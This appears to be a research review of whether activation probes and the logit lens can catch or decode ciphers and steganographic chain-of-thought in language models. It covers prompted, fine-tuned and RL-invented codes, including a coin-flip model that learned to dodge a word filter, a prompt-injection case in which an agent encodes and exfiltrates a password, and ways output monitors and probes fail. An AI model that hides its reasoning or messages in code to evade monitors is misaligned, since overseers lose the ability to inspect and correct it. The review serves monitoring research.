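# Can activation probes read codes that language models learn in training?

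## What is a learned code, and what does an activation probe read?

Large language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read this reasoning, or have a second model read it, to try to catch bad behaviour early. An output monitor is a filter, rule or second model that judges only what the model writes. Output monitors depend on the text meaning what it appears to mean, which it doesn't when a model writes in code. One fallback is to look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it writes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from these activations.

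Probes have done well when the model was given a cipher in its instructions. In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prompted eight open-weight models to disguise text by nine methods, including hexadecimal and acrostics. Their probe identified the coded outputs even when the method was missing from its training data.

A model can also develop a code that nobody supplied. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to track a coin through a series of flips. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the reward its outputs receive. The model received a reward for a correct final answer, and a simple string check reduced the reward when the words "Heads" and "Tails" appeared in the chain of thought. In successful runs, the model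 kept solving the task but wrote "R" and "L" instead. Other runs settled on "S" and "D", or "P" and "D".

Few experiments directly test whether a probe that flags the model given cipher instructions would also flag the model that came to write "R" because training penalised the plain word. Much of the related evidence concerns other kinds of hidden writing, and the names for these overlap confusingly.

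### Four behaviours with overlapping names

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) draws the clearest distinctions, which it uses to compare how readily models learn each behaviour. Encoded reasoning is step-by-step reasoning in a form that people cannot read and that is not disguised as innocent text. In steganographic messaging, the model hides information it already has inside innocent-looking text. Steganographic reasoning combines the two, with the model computing step by step inside text that seems to be about something else. Sometimes the model leaves its reasoning out of the text, so the text contains no code.

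| Behaviour | Example | Does the model compute through the text? | Does the text look innocent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded reasoning | The line "overshadow disclaim marinade" records a running total that goes 1, 0, 2 | Yes | No |
| Steganographic messaging | "The train covers 120 km", with "The" in bold and "covers" in italics, passes on the digits 1, 0, 2 from the prompt | No | Yes |
| Steganographic reasoning | In a list of trial packings for a knapsack puzzle, packing item A or leaving it out records each state of an unrelated calculation | Yes | Yes |
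| Reasoning left out of the text | A row of dots, then the right answer to a multi-step problem | No | Sometimes |

The first three examples adapt schemes that Schulz and his co-authors used. Reasoning in code differs from messaging because the model reads its own code back. It must recover the last value, update it and write down the new one, whereas a model that passes on three digits from its prompt has nothing to work out.

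*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King et al., 2026) divides the left-out kind into two types. In internalised reasoning, the model reasons in its internal computation while it writes, and the particular words contribute nothing. In post-hoc reasoning, the model has its answer at or near the start, and the chain of thought only justifies that answer.

They tell these apart from encoded reasoning by tampering with the chain of thought and measuring how far the probability of the model's original answer falls. One test deletes the chain of thought. If p is the probability of the answer before deletion and q the probability after it, the score is

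(log p − log q) / −(log p + log q),

which is 0 when deletion changes nothing and approaches 1 as q approaches 0. A fall from 0.9 to 0.1 scores about 0.91. Another test swaps in reasoning of the same length from an unrelated task, and a third has a different model reword the text. Text that the model needs in order to reach its answer is load-bearing. Encoded reasoning is load-bearing and suffers under rewording, because the scheme lives in the exact words or punctuation. Internalised reasoning should survive the swap, and post-hoc reasoning should survive deletion. Steganographic messaging would slip past the deletion test too, since the sender does not need the message to answer its own question.

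Skaf and colleagues ran a similar check on the coin model. They forced its chain of thought to open with a fixed "R" or "L", regardless of the first flip. Accuracy dropped from 98% to about 55%, close to guessing, so the model relied on the letters to get its answers.

The labels in the literature do not match these definitions. Skaf and colleagues call the coin code steganographic because it is load-bearing and their monitor fails to detect it. But that monitor only searches for forbidden strings, and a human reader would probably work out what "R" and "L" mean quickly. Schulz and his co-authors classify the same result as encoded reasoning. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, use "steganographic" and "encoded" reasoning interchangeably. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought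 Monitoring* (2025) treats steganography as one form of encoded reasoning, and excludes the mere reuse of words in a constructed language. *NEST* (2026) uses the term most strictly, counting writing as steganographic only if it also conceals that anything is hidden. A claim that reinforcement learning produced "steganography" may therefore mean only that a model replaced one word with one letter.

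### Where a code comes from

A prompted code is an encoding that the prompt instructs the model to use. A taught code is one that people choose and teach the model by fine-tuning (further training on examples). For example, in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on reasoning they had converted to ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. An invented code, such as the coin model's "R" and "L", is one that the model develops during training without being shown an encoding.

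In some experiments, a code has more than one origin. Schulz and his co-authors used reinforcement learning to reward a scheme that the prompt already described. In other runs, they asked the model to design a scheme and then rewarded its use. In the coin experiment, nobody asked for a code.

The written output might look much the same in all of these cases, but there are reasons to expect the model's activations to differ. With a prompted code, the instruction is in the context while the model writes, and the activations at every token draw on that context. A probe can then succeed by detecting the instruction, or some general state of transforming text on request, without detecting the hidden content. With a taught code, there is no such instruction for a probe to detect. With an invented code, the model may not even represent what it is doing as encoding. If "R" has become the model's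 word for heads, the activations need not contain anything that corresponds to disguise, just as a bookkeeper who writes "Dr" for debit isn't enciphering anything.

A code's distance from English may also matter. ROT-13 maps onto English letter by letter, so a model can keep representing English words internally and convert them to the code late in its processing. Fang and Marks note that their set-up may favour this outcome. They fine-tuned with a low-rank method, which restricts how far the weights can move, and trained on translations of the original model's own reasoning. Both choices could have left much of the original model's activation space unchanged. They suggest that reinforcement learning could produce codes that are more complex and harder to map onto English.

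Invented codes also differ from prompted or taught ones in the supply of labelled examples. Anyone who prompts or teaches a code can generate coded text in bulk and knows what each piece means. An invented code comes without a key, and somebody has to notice it before anyone can label it. A monitor for invented codes would therefore have to rely, at least at first, on a frozen probe, which researchers train under some other condition and keep unchanged when the model or condition changes. Researchers retrain a refitted probe on the new condition. If a refitted probe succeeds, the information is still in the activations in a readable form, but only a frozen probe's success shows that a monitor already in place would have raised an alarm.

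### From activations to an alarm

Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and from earlier tokens, then adds it to the vector. We write h for the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and token. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models Revankar and colleagues studied, has 28 layers, and its h has 3,584 entries.

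A linear probe turns h into a single number:

score = w·h + b.

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The constant b shifts the result. We can picture w as a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it. To find w and b, researchers collect activations from labelled examples, convert each score to a probability with the function 1/(1 + e^−score), and adjust w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The probe raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. An activation monitor is a probe or other reader of activations that raises alarms while a model runs.

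Real text has many tokens, so a probe's designer must also decide how to combine their scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect prompts seeking help with cyber attacks. The simplest probe averages the linear score over all tokens. Averaging dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage in a long document, so some of the other designs take a maximum instead. Probes need little extra compute because the model computes its activations anyway, but they perform poorly on data unlike their training data. For example, probes that the team trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. A learned code also changes the data, and quite possibly poses a harder problem for probes, because training alters the model as well as the text.

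Two rates describe a probe's performance at a fixed threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set it off, and recall is the share of real cases it catches. Raising the threshold lowers both. Revankar and colleagues set theirs at a score that 98.5% of 500 harmless responses stayed below, and kept it there for every later test. On a service with a million harmless responses a day, a false-positive rate of 1.5% would mean 15,000 false alarms a day, so the useful figure for a working monitor is often recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate.

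Many papers instead give the AUROC (some write AUC), which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still detect little at a low false-positive rate. Suppose 5% of harmless texts score above every coded text and the rest score below every coded text. The AUROC is then 0.95, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the probe catches no coded texts, because the threshold has to be higher than all their scores.

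The logit lens is another way to read activations, and it needs no labelled examples. A language model's last step multiplies the final residual-stream vector by a fixed matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The token with the highest score is the most likely to come next. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector from an earlier layer to find the token the model would output if it stopped there. Fang and Marks, who credit the method to a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist, found that in the later-middle layers of their ROT-13 model, the lens often gave the English word that the model was about to write in ROT-13. The lens can return only tokens from the vocabulary, so for a concept with no word of its own, it would return whichever token scored highest.

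### What an alarm claims

A probe's alarm can mean different things, the weakest being that the model is encoding something. The probe in *MIRAGE* supports only this claim, and how well it does so depends on the model. It raised no alarms on harmless encoding tasks with Qwen2.5-7B but raised alarms on all of them with Phi-3.5. Revankar and colleagues attribute the false alarms to Phi-3.5's activations, which do not separate explaining Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, from using it to smuggle out a credential.

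A monitor's output might instead mean that the hidden content concerns a particular topic. Kramár and colleagues' probes flag prompts that concern cyber attacks, but the wording of those prompts is not hidden. To use such a probe on coded text, someone has to choose the topic in advance and then show that the probe responds to it in code much as it does in plain language.

The most ambitious claim is to have reconstructed the hidden text. Fang and Marks attempted this by collecting logit-lens readings token by token and having a second model turn the fragments into sentences. Because a reconstruction is rarely just right or wrong, they had a larger model grade each one against the true reasoning. They used the grade for transcripts from two mismatched prompts as a floor.

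Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. On the coin model, a detector of encoding might fail to fire because "R" has become ordinary vocabulary, while a topic probe for "the coin now shows heads" still works. Both are empirical questions. The detector might instead fire on an unfamiliar code without showing whether the hidden content is sensitive or trivial.

### A message that a linear probe cannot read

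A probe can also fail to read information that the activations contain. Suppose a model hides a one-bit message m in two other bits, a and b, so that m is a XOR b (1 when exactly one of them is 1). Suppose also that the four combinations of a and b are equally common, and that the activations hold a and b, each along its own direction, but no other information about m.

| a | b | m = a XOR b | a·b | a + b − 2·a·b |
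|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe computes u·a + v·b plus a constant, for some weights u and v. Without the constant, the two cases with m = 1 score u and v, and the two with m = 0 score 0 and u + v. Subtracting each m = 0 score from each m = 1 score gives u, −u, v and −v. Positive and negative differences are therefore equally common, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, sets both weights to zero and gives every case a probability of 50%.

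Plain accuracy makes the result look a little better. An alarm that goes off whenever a + b exceeds 0.5 is right in three of the four cases, but it also goes off in half of the cases where m is 0. So an alarm can be 75% accurate even when its scores rank cases no better than chance.

The probe can compute m if it is given the product a·b as a third input, because a + b − 2·a·b equals m in every row. A two-layer probe can compute m without the extra input, because ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) also equals m in every row, where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such probes are called MLP probes, after the multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network.

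Anwar and colleagues work with a measure that captures the difference, V-information, which they take over from earlier work. V is a family of permitted decoders. One finds the best prediction of m that any decoder in V can make without the signal, then the best it can make with it, and the improvement is the usable information:

usable information = H(m) − H(m | signal),

where H is the lowest average prediction error, in bits, that the family V can reach. Their own subject is written text and readers with or without the key, but the measure fits probes just as well. With linear probes as V and the pair (a, b) as the signal, the error is 1 bit before and 1 bit after, so the usable information is zero. With two-layer probes it is the full bit. Ordinary Shannon information, which puts no limit on the decoder, is 1 bit either way.

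One can train a linear probe and a two-layer probe on the same activations and compare their accuracy. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of vision models, treats a gap between the two accuracies as a sign of distributed or non-linear encoding. However, a two-layer probe that predicts m correctly from a and b may be computing the exclusive-or itself, so its success does not show that the model computed or used m.

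The same constraint applies to the model's own layers. If the model's next step depends on m, some layer has to combine a and b. From that layer on, the result may well lie along a single direction, where a linear probe can read it. On the sender's side, the model also has to have m in some form before it splits m into a and b, perhaps at an earlier token. A linear probe that fails at one layer and token might therefore still work at another.

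## Why can probes catch a code the model was told to use?

Revankar and colleagues set out to catch an attack that begins with an instruction planted in a document. An AI agent (a language model that can call tools such as email or a code interpreter) retrieves the document and follows the instruction to encode a password and send it out. The message it sends can read as ordinary prose.

To train the probe, they wrote pairs of prompts from a fixed template. One prompt in each pair asks an ordinary question, and the other asks the model to encode a given string and append the result. They used nine encodings, with 100 to 200 examples of each. Some encode the string character by character or rearrange its characters, such as hexadecimal, a keyed Caesar cipher and columnar transposition, which reorders the letters. Others hide the string in readable text, using the first letters of lines, the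 lengths of words, chains of synonyms, sound-alike words, the mood of sentences or the paraphrase of a story. The activations came from the upper layers at every token the model wrote.

### A direction that nine encodings share

For each encoding s, the authors compared average activations:

v_s = (mean of h while the model encodes with s) − (mean of h while it answers normally).

The result is a mean-difference direction, which points from ordinary answering towards encoding. The directions for the nine encodings were partly aligned, with cosine similarities between pairs ranging from 0.32 to 0.64, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. Unrelated encodings should give similarities near 0, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. A subspace of at most five dimensions captured 20–40% of the variance between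 encoding and ordinary answering, whereas five random directions would capture about 0.14%.

This overlap is why a probe can catch an encoding it wasn't trained on. Revankar and colleagues trained probes on eight encodings, tested them on the ninth, and repeated this until each of the nine had been left out once. Seven of the eight models averaged an AUROC of 0.997 or better. Mistral-7B averaged 0.975, and its errors were on encodings that work through word choice: 0.892 for synonym chains, 0.873 for acrostics and 0.762 for narrative paraphrase. The nine Mistral scores in the paper's breakdown average about 0.947, so 0.975 may be too high. The researchers suggest that Mistral represents choosing words to carry a hidden meaning much as it represents ordinary writing.

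They also subtracted the encoding direction from Qwen2.5-7B's activations while it wrote. At a moderate strength, successful encodings fell from ten out of ten to seven, and the model still answered all six harmless prompts coherently. The direction therefore seems to contribute to the encoding, although the test used only ten prompts and most encodings survived.

For all nine arrows, only one prompt in each pair includes the request to encode. We therefore can't tell from the overlap alone whether the shared direction represents the request or the encoding itself.

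### How much the text gives away

Revankar and colleagues argue that their probe reads the computation and not the text. In the abstract they set their full monitor's AUROC of 0.918 on agent tasks against 0.518 for output-only detection. But 0.518 is the score of a single method, perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text. Other text-only methods did much better on held-out encodings with Qwen2.5-7B:

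| Method | Mean AUROC | Worst encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.518 | – |
| Six surface statistics | 0.816 | – |
| Classifier on word frequencies | 0.818 | 0.552 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small text model | 0.846 | 0.295 |
| Qwen2.5-7B reading the finished text | 0.890 | 0.084 |
| The activation probe | 0.997 | 0.983 |

The six statistics are length, character entropy, and the shares of letters, digits, capitals and special characters. In a separate test with prompt-injection attacks, the share of digits alone scored 0.874, while the probe scored 0.969.

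The static encoder in the fifth row is the closest comparison. The authors ran the same model over the finished responses and trained the same kind of probe on the activations. Its mean score over nine encodings was 0.890 with the original formatting and 0.903 with matched chat formatting. They take the remaining gap of 9.4 points as evidence that the signal lies in "generation-time dynamics". With the original formatting, though, one encoding accounts for most of the shortfall. If word-length coding scored 0.084, the other eight averaged about 0.99. At 0.084, the classifier ranked the cases almost exactly backwards, so the finished text did separate the two classes, but the direction learned from the other eight encodings pointed the wrong way.

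The word "dynamics" raises another problem. If the model had been given the original prompt along with the finished response, it would have recomputed essentially the same activations it had while writing, because activations never depend on later tokens. The static encoder read the response without that prompt. Apart from details of processing, any advantage the generation-time probe has over the static encoder must therefore come from the prompt, which contains the instruction to encode.

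### From paired prompts to agents

The training data are synthetic and tidy, and the probe performed worse as the tests became more realistic. On prompt-injection attacks built from published templates, it scored between 0.928 and 0.969 on three models. On 126 agent scenarios with Qwen2.5-7B, 81 of which were attacks, the same probe reading scored 0.677. It caught 31 attacks, and the model refused another 27. The paper's main explanation for the remaining 23 is that the agent handed the encoding to a tool, so the model did no encoding for the probe to detect.

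To catch these, they read the encoding direction at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Harmless requests averaged 0.62 there and attacks only 0.11, so a low score, rather than a high one, counted as suspicious. The authors interpret this reversal as the difference between a model about to do a transformation itself and one about to delegate it. The second reading scored 0.913 alone and 0.918 combined with the first, so nearly all of the combined performance comes from activations that precede any coded text.

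False alarms varied even more. On the 46 harmless encoding tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's probe flagged none and Phi-3.5's flagged all. The false alarm rate for Mistral-7B was 18.8%. Adding 200 explanations of encodings to the data used to set Mistral's threshold brought its rate below 5%. Phi-3.5's probe had scored a perfect 1.000 on every held-out encoding, so the leave-one-out test did not reveal its false alarms.

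Even when the probe correctly detects a code, it cannot reveal the plaintext, because the training labels are the same for all nine encodings and don't identify the string the model hid.

### Detecting the request or the encoding

Deception research has met the same ambiguity. Many lie-detection probes train on pairs of instructions, one honest and one deceptive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied". Carried over to encoding, with the two kinds of prompt equally common, it reads

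agreement = ½ [(1 − e₀) + e₁],

where e₁ is the share of requests to encode on which the model does encode, and e₀ is the share of ordinary prompts on which it encodes anyway. If e₁ is 1 and e₀ is 0, the two labels agree in every case, and no score on those data can separate a probe for the request from a probe for the act. For a model that encodes out of habit on every prompt, e₀ is 1 as well and agreement drops to one half.

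| | The model encodes | The model does not encode |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt asks for encoding | *MIRAGE*'s training examples | Refused injections |
| The prompt does not ask | A learned habit, which *MIRAGE* did not test | Ordinary answers |

The refusals partly test whether the probe merely detects a request to encode. Qwen2.5-14B received 1,266 injected requests to encode a credential and refused most of them. A probe that detected only the request should have ranked nearly all of these cases above harmless responses, but the AUROC was 0.640. On the 35 outputs in which the model wrote an encoded credential, it was 1.000. So the request alone does not set off the probe. The probe can also fire when the model fails to encode correctly. In 120 trials with prompts designed to evade the monitor, Qwen2.5-7B produced a correct encoding only six times, yet the probe raised 49 alarms. The paper's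 finding that no attack evaded the probe while encoding correctly therefore rests on six cases. The probe seems to detect that a model is working on an encoding task, successfully or not. Refusals are an imperfect control, though, because their text also differs from that of coded replies.

Work on collusion between agents has gone further in separating the instruction to collude from collusion itself. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) introduced linear probes that distinguish colluding agents from honest ones. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) adds agents that refuse the same collusion instruction, and agents that acquired the goal through fine-tuning, with no instruction in the prompt. It reports that probes still identified the agents with a fine-tuned goal, even in messages written before any of them argued for it in public. This is encouraging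 for monitoring models that were given no instruction, but a hidden goal may leave different traces than a code does.

The choice of instruction can also largely determine how well a probe works. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that this choice explained 70.6% of the variance in deception probes' performance. They conclude that instruction pairs capture the intent to deceive more than any particular deceptive content. An encoding probe trained on instruction pairs could likewise depend on the intent to encode.

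### Topic probes on encoded prompts

Recognising an encoding task is easier than telling what a coded text is about. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) reports an eight-prompt pilot in which a Qwen model saw examples of a random letter-for-letter cipher and then a politically sensitive question written in it. A frozen probe for political sensitivity scored the enciphered questions like harmless controls through the layers that normally pick up the topic. The score rose in later layers, but the paper could not determine whether the model was partly recovering the meaning or the probe was responding to the processing of a cipher.

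In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) show how easily such a probe can appear to work. They tested probes on Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content. They trained the probes on harmful and harmless requests in plain text, then applied them unchanged to 19 encodings of those requests. An ordinary significance test suggested that the probes could detect harmful content in 17 encodings on Llama Guard 3 and 12 on WildGuard. However, the harmful and harmless requests differed in length, and the encodings preserved the difference. Controlling for length reduced the counts to six and seven. Two further controls, for scores on ciphers that the underlying model could not decode and for requests the probe had already seen in plain text, reduced them to three and four. All of the remaining encodings were surface changes such as look-alike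 letters, invisible characters or reversed word order. For true ciphers, Zhang and colleagues call the result unmeasured, because a linear probe's failure to detect harmful content does not show that the model failed to decode the cipher.

A topic probe needs a model that understands the cipher. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), probes for harmful content scored about 0.60 on five ciphers that Llama-3.1-8B could not read. After fine-tuning taught the model those ciphers, the same probes scored 0.9885 without being retrained. In that second test, the model was reading codes it had been taught, whereas *MIRAGE* tested models that were writing.

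### What a practised code might lack

Prompting also limits which behaviours researchers can study. Fang and Marks prompted four open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, to reason in ROT-13. None could do so legibly, even when asked for the capital of Hawaii. The models in *MIRAGE* had an easier task because the prompt supplied the string and they only had to encode it. The evidence on prompted codes therefore covers hidden messages much better than encoded reasoning.

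Revankar and colleagues did not test a trained code, so their results don't show whether their probe would detect one. A model that has practised a code may use it as ordinary vocabulary, as the coin model uses "R", with no explicit transformation left for the probe to detect. In one of the paper's controls, foreign-language responses scored low on the encoding direction, although they too express a meaning in different words. The probe might score a fluent code more like a foreign language than like hexadecimal.

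Mistral's results support this too, since the probe was weakest on narrative paraphrase, the encoding closest to ordinary writing. Training that rewards a model for innocent-looking text could favour codes like this. The reading at the end of the prompt might do even worse on a model that encodes by habit, because the prompt would contain no encoding task for the model to plan.

Training could also disrupt a frozen probe by changing the typical ranges of activation entries, even if the encoding direction remained. The probe normalises each activation vector and then rescales every entry by its typical range. Without either step, false alarms on ordinary questions, coding and mathematics rose from 0% to between 83% and 98%.

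There is also reason to expect that probes that catch codes a model was told to use will catch some codes it learns in training. A model penalised in training for using a word may still form that word internally and replace it just before writing. A probe might detect that substitution even though the prompt didn't ask for it. This seems most likely early in training, or when the code is too complicated for the model to use fluently.

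The closest evidence comes from *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), which trained one linear probe on activations from several fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B, some of which had been taught ciphers. The probe flagged harmful prompts with 96.8–99.5% accuracy in versions that had learned other ciphers. Every enciphered test prompt was harmful, so the probe may have been detecting the cipher more than the harm. That would mean a probe can detect a learned cipher even when the model has no instruction to use one. But the test prompts were themselves in cipher, whereas a model that encodes out of habit may receive prompts in plain text, and the probe had already been trained on models with taught ciphers. When it was trained on plain text alone, it had limited success with unfamiliar ciphers.

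## Can the meaning be read when fine-tuning taught the code?

A model that has learned a code through fine-tuning needs no instruction to use it, so a probe that succeeds on such a model can't be detecting that instruction. The probe in *MIRAGE* might have been. Fine-tuning also lets researchers study encoded reasoning, which open-weight models mostly failed to produce when prompted.

### A model that reasons in ROT-13

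Claude 3.5 Haiku could follow an instruction to reason in ROT-13, but Anthropic does not publish its weights, so outsiders cannot inspect its activations. Fang and Marks therefore taught the cipher to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model with open weights and 80 layers.

The researchers started with prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. The model answered each prompt in its usual way, and they then converted its chain of thought to ROT-13 and left the final answer in English. This produced about 85,500 training examples.

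Fang and Marks fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction to it. The model then computes with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. With the rank set to 8, the correction can change a matrix's output along at most eight directions. For a square matrix with 8,192 rows, the correction has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 67 million in W.

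The test had fifty questions, each involving two intermediate facts. One asks for the capital of the first female American astronaut's home state. The intermediate facts are Sally Ride and California, and the answer is Sacramento. The model answered 72% of the questions correctly. Its chain of thought, converted back to English, named the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%, allowing for small spelling mistakes.

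These figures don't establish that the model needed the cipher text to answer the questions, because a model of this size may know enough to answer many of them without writing out the steps. The experiment is a good test of whether the written reasoning can be recovered from the activations, but a weaker test of whether the model depended on it.

### One word through the layers

Another question asks for the capital of the state where the US president in 1905 was born. At one point in its chain of thought, the model writes that the capital of New York is Albany, followed by a question about whether that is right. "Albany" in ROT-13 is "Nyonal". The table compares this passage with Fang and Marks's published logit-lens readings of it.

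| Source | Text |
|---|---|
| English meaning | capital of New York is Albany. Wait |
| Lens at layer 40 | State aley State ch rather easy therefore ep wait |
| Lens at layer 60 | capital capt ital city New NY Albany ork state Albany Wait |
| Lens at layer 58, confident readings only | capital city state capital York Albany correct |
| What the model wrote | pncvgny bs Arj Lbex vf Nyonal. Jnvg |

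At layer 40, "Albany" appears nowhere in the lens transcript of the model's answer. At layer 60 it appears twice in this passage, the first time apparently before the model has finished writing "York". At the last layer the lens by definition returns the token the model is about to write, which is a piece of "Nyonal". The English word therefore becomes readable and then disappears within the second half of the network. Other words become readable earlier, such as "Roosevelt", which is readable at layer 40.

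Fang and Marks measured this across all fifty questions by computing the probability that the lens gave to the correct English translation of each word. The average peaked around layer 58. It has to fall by the final layer, because that layer must produce cipher text. The rise before the peak is harder to explain. The earlier layers may not have settled on the next word, or they may represent it in a form that the model's output matrix cannot turn into the right token.

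Fang and Marks compare the result to earlier findings that the middle layers of multilingual models represent text in many languages in a form close to the dominant language. Some of their own readings fit this comparison. For example, where the English has "I know that", the lens at layer 60 returns "rằng", the Vietnamese word for "that". This suggests that the vector represents something more general than a particular English word.

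### From fragments to sentences

Lens readings are too broken to serve as a transcript, so Fang and Marks built a pipeline to turn them into readable text. It takes the top reading at layer 58 for each token, then drops low-scoring readings and repeated words, which are common because a word in ROT-13 usually takes up several tokens. Fang and Marks give the remaining fragments to a small model, Llama-8B, explain that they come from a corrupted transcript, and have it rewrite them as a legible paragraph. Llama-70B then grades the paragraph against the true reasoning on a scale from 0 to 10.

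All fifty questions have nearly the same form, so a reconstruction can resemble the real reasoning even when every fact in it is wrong. Reasoning about Sally Ride's birthplace, for example, looks much like reasoning about Mark Twain's. The grades for mismatched transcripts therefore provide a floor for comparison. Reconstructions from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. The confidence threshold improved the results significantly, but averaging over neighbouring layers helped little.

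No step of the pipeline uses the cipher's key, and Fang and Marks call the method fully unsupervised. But they chose layer 58 by comparing lens readings with the known English translations. Someone facing an unknown code would have to choose the layer another way, perhaps by running the lens at every layer and keeping the most coherent result. That would probably have worked here, since the layer 40 transcript is visibly garbled.

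The rewriting step also introduces errors. For a question about the Secretary of State in 2009, the true reasoning mentioned only Hillary Clinton, who served under Barack Obama. The lens fragments contained both names, but also "Cond" several times. Llama-8B's paragraph put Condoleezza Rice in office in 2009 under George W. Bush, then discussed Clinton's birthplace. "Cond" may reflect a candidate answer that the model represented internally but never wrote down, or it may be noise.

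In the Sally Ride example, the paragraph correctly gives her birth year as 1951, but that year isn't in the fragments. Llama-8B presumably added it from its training. The paragraph also gives her birthplace as Sacramento, although the original reasoning mentioned only California. An investigator reading the paragraph can't tell which facts came from the activations, so the raw fragments are better evidence, though they are harder to read.

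### Probes built from plain English

Fang and Marks also tested whether they could find a chosen concept in the encoded reasoning. To build a probe for Sally Ride, they gave the fine-tuned model her name in plain English after an empty chain of thought. They took the activations at the last token of the name and subtracted the activations for random words. They then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting direction and the activations at each token of the encoded reasoning.

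The similarity rose where the cipher text mentioned the concept, and it rose more than for random controls. The difference was largest around layer 20 and declined slowly in later layers. The lens peaked much later, at layer 58, probably because the two methods measure different things. The probe comes from a name that the model has just read, whereas the lens estimates the word that the model will write next. These peaks would fit a model that first recovers the meaning of its own cipher text and later picks the next word. The comparison used average similarities, though, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms such a probe would raise.

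Probes for harmful content give stronger evidence that a plain-text probe can transfer to a learned cipher. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, frozen probes scored near chance on unfamiliar ciphers but came close to their plain-text score of 0.9990 once the model had learned those ciphers. In *Trojan-Speak* (Sel, He and colleagues, 2026), plain-text probes scored no better than chance on ciphered input (0.27–0.46) before the model learned the cipher and 0.97–0.99 afterward.

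These comparisons use the same ciphered text and the same probe and change only the model, so differences in length between harmful and harmless requests can't explain the improvement by themselves. Such differences were a possible explanation for results in earlier work on encoded prompts. Here, the probe must be responding to something the model computes after it has learned to read the cipher.

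In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, however, a probe trained on plain text had only limited success on unfamiliar ciphers. Adding one family of ciphers to its training data improved it sharply, and adding more families brought smaller gains. These results may differ from those in *Segment-Level Coherence* partly because the probes used different activations. This probe used one layer and only the last token of the input, whereas the probe in *Segment-Level Coherence* combined activations from all layers and averaged its scores over many tokens. If the deciphered meaning is present only at some layers and tokens, a probe limited to one layer and one token could miss it. The models and ciphers also differed, so this explanation remains a guess.

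The benchmark's confound between ciphers and harm may also explain the improvement, and it affects another of the paper's findings. When the researchers removed the direction their probe used and fitted a new probe, it did almost as well, and they could repeat this for about 100 directions with similar results. This could mean harmful content leaves a highly redundant trace, which would help a monitor whose direction had stopped working after further training. It could also mean enciphered and ordinary prompts differ in a great many ways.

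### Why fine-tuning left English inside

The caveat from Fang and Marks that their set-up may have favoured this result is easier to follow with some notation. Let x be a piece of English reasoning, M(x) the word that the original model would write next, and R the ROT-13 cipher. The original model wrote the English text behind the training data, so the next word in that text is M(x). After conversion, the fine-tuned model receives R(x) and has to write R(M(x)). It can do this in three steps:

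R(x) → x → M(x) → R(M(x)).

The middle step is the original model's computation, which the weights already contain, so training only has to add a step that deciphers the context and a step that enciphers the next word. A model that reasoned directly in cipher would have to relearn the middle step and would fit the training text no better.

The use of LoRA supports the same conclusion, since a rank-8 correction could plausibly add a letter substitution to the model but seems much less likely to rebuild the way the model reasons. Fang and Marks also left the output matrix unchanged during training. The lens uses this matrix to convert vectors into words, so a vector that stood for "Albany" in the original model still stood for "Albany" after fine-tuning.

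We should therefore expect to find English inside this model even if most other ways of acquiring a code would remove it. The experiment still shows that the lens could read the intermediate English, which the three-step solution doesn't guarantee. But we can learn little from it about training that supplies no English original for the model to translate.

The probes for harmful content have a similar limitation. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, fine-tuning began by teaching the model to translate ordinary English prompts into the cipher. This training probably leads the model to connect the enciphered text to its existing representation of the English, which a plain-text probe is trained to detect.

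Researchers could test the argument by teaching the same cipher in other ways. They could fine-tune all the weights, use transcripts from a different model, or reward correct answers without providing transcripts. If the lens still returned English, the translation explanation would be much weaker.

### A secret carried in ordinary prose

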